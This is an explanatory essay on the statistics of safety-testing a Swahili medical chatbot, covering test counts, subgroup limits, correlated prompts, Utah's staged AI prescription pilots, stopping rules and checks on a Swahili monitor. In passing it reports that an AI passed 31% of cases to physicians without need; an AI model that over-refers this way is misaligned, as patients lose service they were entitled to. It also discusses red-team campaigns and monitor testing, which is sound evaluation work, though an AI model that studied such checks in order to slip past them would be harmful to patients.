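Before testing its chatbot in Swahili, the company has to decide how many questions to ask and how to divide them among topics and patients. Suppose it can pay clinicians to grade 3,000 answers and picks the questions in proportion to use. A group that makes up 1% of use, perhaps pregnant women asking about medicines, gets 30 questions. If all 3,000 answers are safe, the company can be 95% confident that the overall unsafe rate is below about 0.1%, but for the pregnant women it can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 9.5%.

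A serious problem in such a small group would barely change the average. If the chatbot gave pregnant women unsafe answers 5% of the time and everyone else only safe ones, the overall unsafe rate would be 0.05%. The 30 tests would produce no unsafe answers about one time in five (0.95³⁰ = 21%).

Published results also become less precise when researchers divide them into subgroups. In *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how well models adapt to a user's state, human graders found 13 failures in 360 safety cases, a rate of 3.6% (95% confidence interval 1.9% to 6.1%). Claude failed at almost the same rate, in 3 of 90 cases, but its interval was wider, from 0.7% to 9.4%. Models failed 6 of 72 cases with one type of guidance and 1 of 72 without guidance, and even this sixfold difference wasn't statistically significant.

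### Setting a limit on the unsafe rate

If the true unsafe rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, the company needs enough tests that a clean result would happen no more than 5% of the time if the rate really were p:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 tests for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives the approximate limit, so 300 clean tests put the limit at about 1%.

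A company that allows a few failures needs more tests to support the same limit.

| Limit on the unsafe rate | Tests with no failures | Tests with one failure | Tests with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Requiring a perfect score needs the fewest tests, but it will often reject a chatbot that is good enough. A chatbot with a true unsafe rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would get through 299 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. The company should choose the number of tests and the number of failures it will accept before it starts. If it keeps adding tests until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

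### Several groups at once

Each of these limits has its own 5% risk of error, and the risks add up. If 12 groups each had a true unsafe rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one would pass 2,995 tests by luck is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. To keep the chance of any such mistake to 5%, the company can divide the 5% by 12:

n ≥ ln(0.05/12) / ln(0.999) ≈ 5,480 tests per group

That comes to about 65,700 tests in total. The company needs this stricter standard if it will launch for whichever groups pass and wants all the limits to hold at the same time. If it would launch only when all 12 groups pass, 2,995 tests each are enough, because any one bad group would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

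Dividing use by several characteristics at once makes the number of tests unmanageable. Ten languages, four groups of users and three applications make 120 combinations, and running 2,995 tests on each would take about 359,000 tests. A clinician who graded one answer a minute for seven hours a day would need about 856 working days to grade them all. With a limit of 1%, the total would be only about 36,000 tests, or 85 days of grading.

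### Showing that Swahili is no worse than English

A comparison with English needs a different calculation, because both rates are uncertain. If the true unsafe rate is p in both languages and the company will accept a difference of up to d, the number of tests per language is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly accepting a difference as large as d to 5%. The 0.842 gives the company an 80% chance of passing if the languages really are equally safe. With an unsafe rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, the company needs about 1,470 tests per language.

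Narrowing the margin from 2 points to half a point multiplies the number of tests by 16, to about 23,500 per language. But the 2-point margin would accept a Swahili rate of almost 7%, two-fifths higher than the English rate. The number of tests is also sensitive to the true Swahili rate. If that rate were 6%, the company would need about 6,400 tests per language at the 2-point margin to have the same chance of passing.

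Asking the same questions in both languages can reduce the number of tests needed, because a question the model fails in both doesn't affect the difference between the failure rates. If half of the failures in each language are on questions the model also fails in the other, about 770 matched pairs could replace 1,470 separate tests per language. The company would first have to check that overlap in a small trial. In the Canadian part of the government exercise, failures in English and Cantonese were often on different questions.

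Detecting an improvement can take more tests than setting a limit. Kaur calculates that showing a fall in the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect that fall only 23% of the time, although a result with no unsafe responses on AdvBench is enough to rule out a rate of 1%.

### Why 300 prompts may not be 300 tests

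These numbers assume that the questions are a random sample of what the group asks, that the tests are independent (the result of one doesn't help predict another), that graders make no mistakes and that the product stays the same. If graders miss 40% of unsafe answers, 299 clean tests rule out only rates above about 1.7%, rather than 1%.

Testers often break that last assumption without noticing. A company might write 30 medication questions, have a language model reword each one ten ways, and count 300 tests. But a chatbot that knows the right dose in one wording will probably know it in the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research:

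effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.1, the company's 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent tests. With ρ = 0.5 the equivalent is about 55 tests, and if the versions always pass or fail together it is 30. The formula is an approximation, and Kaur warns against using its result to calculate an exact confidence interval. Counting only the 30 original questions is the cautious choice and brings the limit back to 9.5%.

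Repeating a prompt has the same weakness. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a test that sent each prompt three times. The least safe model failed in about 31.9% of attempts, but a small set of prompts produced most of the failures. Roughly two-thirds of prompts had no failures in three attempts, compared with about 32% (0.681³) if the failures had been spread evenly over the prompts.

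Published results can leave the unit of counting unclear. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts got a reply worse than a standard refusal. As Kaur points out, Anthropic had collected five replies per prompt, or 1,640 replies, and didn't say how many were bad. The card's figures can be used to estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts get a bad reply, but not to calculate the share of replies that are bad, which is the rate users experience. Among nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate published with exact counts of both failures and tests.

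### Merging groups and borrowing from them

The company can save tests by merging groups. If it merges adults' and children's doses and asks about 150 questions on each, a result with no unsafe answers limits the average unsafe rate to 1%, but the rate for either group could still be nearly 2%. Merging makes sense where the same faults would affect both groups, as with booking appointments for adults and children. It is a poor choice for doses, where the child's weight changes the right answer. The company also has to decide whether to merge before it sees the results, or it could hide one group's high unsafe rate by averaging it with a safer group's.

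A statistical model can merge groups partly. It starts from each group's own results and pulls the estimate towards the average of all the groups, most strongly where a group has few tests. This is called borrowing strength, and one common version is

estimate = (n × group's own rate + m × overall rate) / (n + m)

where n is the group's number of tests and m is larger when the groups have turned out to be more alike. If 3 of 30 answers to speakers of a coastal dialect are unsafe, the overall unsafe rate is 2% and m is 70, the estimate for the dialect is (30 × 10% + 70 × 2%) / 100, or 4.4%.

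4.4% is probably a better estimate than 10% if the three failures were partly bad luck, but it understates the problem by more than half if the dialect really does confuse the chatbot. The method is least accurate for a group unlike all the others, which is often the group the company most needs to know about. The equation that Koyejo and colleagues fitted to ten languages relied on a similar assumption, that few prompts had large problems specific to one language.

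Borrowing results from other groups helps a company decide where to test next, but it shouldn't be enough to clear a high-risk group that has few tests of its own. The company should print the raw count, 3 in 30, beside the estimate.

### Testing the likeliest failures first

A company could ask 30 questions in each of the 120 combinations and then test the ten that look worst more thoroughly. The first round takes 3,600 tests, and setting a limit of 1% for those ten takes 2,990 more. The total is 6,590 tests, compared with about 36,000 for testing all 120 combinations thoroughly.

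The short test would catch most very bad combinations. It would show at least one failure 96% of the time for a combination with an unsafe rate of 10%, but only 26% of the time for one with a rate of 1%, so the company can't claim that the other 110 combinations meet the 1% limit. The company also needs new questions for the longer test, because the ten combinations look worst partly because of bad luck, and reusing their first results would exaggerate how unsafe they are.

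The company could do even less testing by skipping the short test and having experts name the worst combinations, but the experts may guess wrong. Few people would have predicted that Grok's models would be least safe in English. If the company tests only children's doses in Swahili because it expects them to be the weak point, a good result also applies to appointment bookings only if children's doses are in fact riskier.

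### What a clean result can prove about rare harms

In July 2026, Kaur examined how much a clean result should change somebody's mind. The analysis compares two possibilities, that a model's unsafe rate is p or that it is half of p. After n clean tests, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The table applies this to 520 clean tests, the size of AdvBench, assuming the two rates are equally likely at the start. The last column gives Kaur's figures for how many clean tests would cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold.

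| Higher rate | Lower rate | Chance of the higher rate after 520 clean tests | Clean tests for a tenfold change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | almost 50% | 460,514 |

A test run with no failures is therefore strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. Kaur uses this to argue against critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless. Seven of the eight test sets in the analysis are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

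How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, the odds that it is unsafe have to fall a hundredfold. According to Kaur, this takes 915 tests without a failure for a failure rate of 1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%. For rates below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 tests without a failure wouldn't halve the odds, and Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

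The analysis also compares a clean result with a single failure. If the unsafe rate were 1%, 520 tests should produce about five failures, so a clean result would be very informative, and even one failure would be a fairly good sign. For rates below about 0.13%, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result.

Some of these numbers depend on Kaur's choices. A tenfold change takes 4,602 clean tests when comparing a rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%, but would take only about 2,300 if the second rate were near zero. The ceiling of 100,000 tests is also an assumption. A company could send a model more prompts than that, though it would struggle to find people to grade the replies. With either change, a few hundred prompts would still not be informative about a fatal error that happens once in 100,000 answers.

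### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

Kaur argues that improving the tests is more efficient than adding more of them. In an invented example, a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence about a rate of 0.1%.

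To judge the team's work, we need its success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones. If it succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns in a row would provide less evidence of safety than one failed campaign by the first team. Each campaign counts as one test, however many messages the attackers send, because they base each message on the last reply.

The company can measure how well its testers find faults by planting some. For example, it could prepare a version of the chatbot that treats a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, and see whether a team of Kenyan nurses finds the error without a hint. It should also give the same nurses a version that clinicians consider safe, to see how often they raise false alarms. If the nurses find most planted faults and then find none in the real chatbot, that is useful evidence against faults of that kind, but it doesn't give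 an unsafe rate.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes another way to study replies too rare to appear in a few samples. It combines steering, which pushes a model towards a chosen kind of behaviour, with statistical methods for rare events. Such methods often make a failure more common, count how often it occurs, then correct for the increase. The paper reports that estimates from one set of requests predicted average and worst-case harm on others. Steering usually requires access to the model's internals, so the company would have to ask its supplier to do the steering.

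### Utah's staged pilot of AI prescriptions

Where the company can't run enough tests before launch, it can release the service in stages and collect evidence while people check the chatbot's work. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health announced a state-authorised pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

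1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample, along with every case involving a side effect or a referral to a human.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says reviews in the last stage are weekly, while ABC News describes a monthly 10% sample. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

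If physicians found no errors in the first 100 patients, Utah could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%. If they had still found none after 500 patients, the limit would be about 0.6%. Both limits assume that patients are independent and that physicians catch every error. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such reactions among 500 patients.

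Much of the reassurance therefore comes from the choice of task. The pilot covers only adults, excludes severe acne and offers only treatments for the skin, which the AI selects from a preapproved list, so a mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. The Kenyan company couldn't say that about repeat prescriptions for heart disease or diabetes, where results from 500 patients would be much less reassuring.

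The 95% target is also looser than requiring a stage with no errors. With 5 disagreements in 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. But a disagreement needn't mean that the AI was dangerous. In a separate Utah pilot, AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They also thought that 31% of the cases the AI had passed to them didn't need a physician. The company should count dangerous mistakes, missing information and excessive caution separately.

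The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla limits the pilot to the services in the company's proposal and requires all parties to sign any amendment. The office set stricter targets for a third company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they check before the prescription goes out, and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A system that only just passed, with 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second, could still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6% after the first stage and about 1.6% in the second. Legion's AI must also hand over to a clinician at once if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for one.

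Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in staged pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". If ten of a month's 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, reviewing a random 10% will miss all ten about 35% of the time. But reviewing every prescription indefinitely would remove most of the savings from using AI. A reasonable compromise is to keep full review for prescriptions that could do serious harm and sample the rest.

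Staged releases also provide little evidence about small groups. A group with 1% of use would supply about five of the first 500 patients, and five cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above 45%. In an early update on the renewal pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that measuring effects on specific groups of patients would come later. By then, the office had heard informal praise for the tool's multilingual support. The Kenyan company should reserve places in each stage for older patients, pregnant women and speakers of coastal dialects, rather than admitting whoever signs up first.

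### Stopping rules and monitoring in Swahili

A stopping rule states in advance which results will pause the service. Suppose the company accepts an unsafe rate of 0.5% for adults' medication questions and has clinicians review the first 200 answers. At that rate, about one answer would be unsafe, and the company could decide to pause at four. The rule would then stop the service by mistake only about 2% of the time if the true rate is 0.5%, and would stop it 85% of the time if the true rate is 3%. Checking the rule again every week would raise the chance of a false alarm, so the company should also plan the number of checks. One mistake that could have killed somebody should pause the service whatever the count.

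Once clinicians stop reading every answer, the rule depends on the monitor, the software that flags suspicious conversations. Like the product's filter, the monitor may catch far fewer unsafe answers in Swahili than in English, so the company has to test it in Swahili before relying on it. If clinicians prepare 29 realistic Swahili conversations, each with a different unsafe answer, and the monitor flags all of them, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 90% of failures like those (0.9²⁹ = 4.7%).

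Clinicians should also read a random sample of conversations that the monitor didn't flag, since the prepared conversations contain only mistakes somebody thought of. Patients need a way to report problems in Swahili, and somebody who reads Swahili has to receive the reports.

Human reviewers need checking as well. A pharmacist who has approved hundreds of correct orders may stop looking closely at the next one. The company can occasionally slip wrong orders into the queue, with a safeguard that keeps them from reaching patients, and record how often the pharmacist catches them.

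### Tests and decisions for the Kenyan service

The company can now divide its tests by risk instead of by use. The results below are invented, and Kenyan clinicians would have to agree on the limits. The questions include formal Swahili and the mix of Swahili and English that many patients type.

| Stratum | Highest acceptable unsafe rate | Tests and failures | Rates ruled out (95% confidence) | Decision |
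|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health questions | 1% | 299, none | Above 1% | Launch and review a sample |
| Adults' doses | 0.5% | 947, one | Above 0.5% | Launch, with clinicians reviewing the first 200 answers |
| Children's doses | 0.5% | 598, six | Above about 2% | Don't launch; send parents to a clinician |
| Pregnant patients' medicines | 0.5% | 120, none | Above about 2.5% | A clinician approves each answer before the patient sees it |
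| Appointment booking | 1% | 473, one | Above 1% | Launch, with a confirmation message to the patient |
| Repeat prescription orders | 0.1% | 300, none | Above 1% | Start with 100 patients; a pharmacist approves every order |
| Attacks on the ordering tool | No false order accepted | Five separate campaigns, one successful | None, because attackers choose what to send | Fix the weakness and repeat the campaigns before releasing the tool |

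The first six rows require 2,737 tests in total, fewer than the 3,000 that the company might have spread in proportion to use. Each limit has 95% confidence on its own. To be 95% confident that all six limits hold at once, the company would need more tests in every row. Everyday questions, for example, would need 477 clean tests instead of 299.

The chatbot had no failures on pregnant patients' questions or repeat prescriptions, but the company has run too few tests to show that the failure rates are within its limits. On children's doses, the chatbot failed 6 of 598 tests, a rate of 1%, which is twice the limit. More tests of the same version would probably confirm the problem, so the company could instead have the chatbot ask for the child's weight first, then test it again on questions that nobody used to design the fix.

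For repeat prescriptions, the pharmacist's approvals can supply the missing evidence. At 50 orders a day, the company would have 2,995 checked orders in about two months. If the pharmacist found no mistakes in them, and caught the wrong orders that the company had deliberately added, the company could consider switching to checks after the fact for the medicines that made up most of those orders. Several orders from one patient wouldn't count as independent tests, so the wait would be longer than two months. If the supplier replaced the model during that time, the company would have to start counting again.
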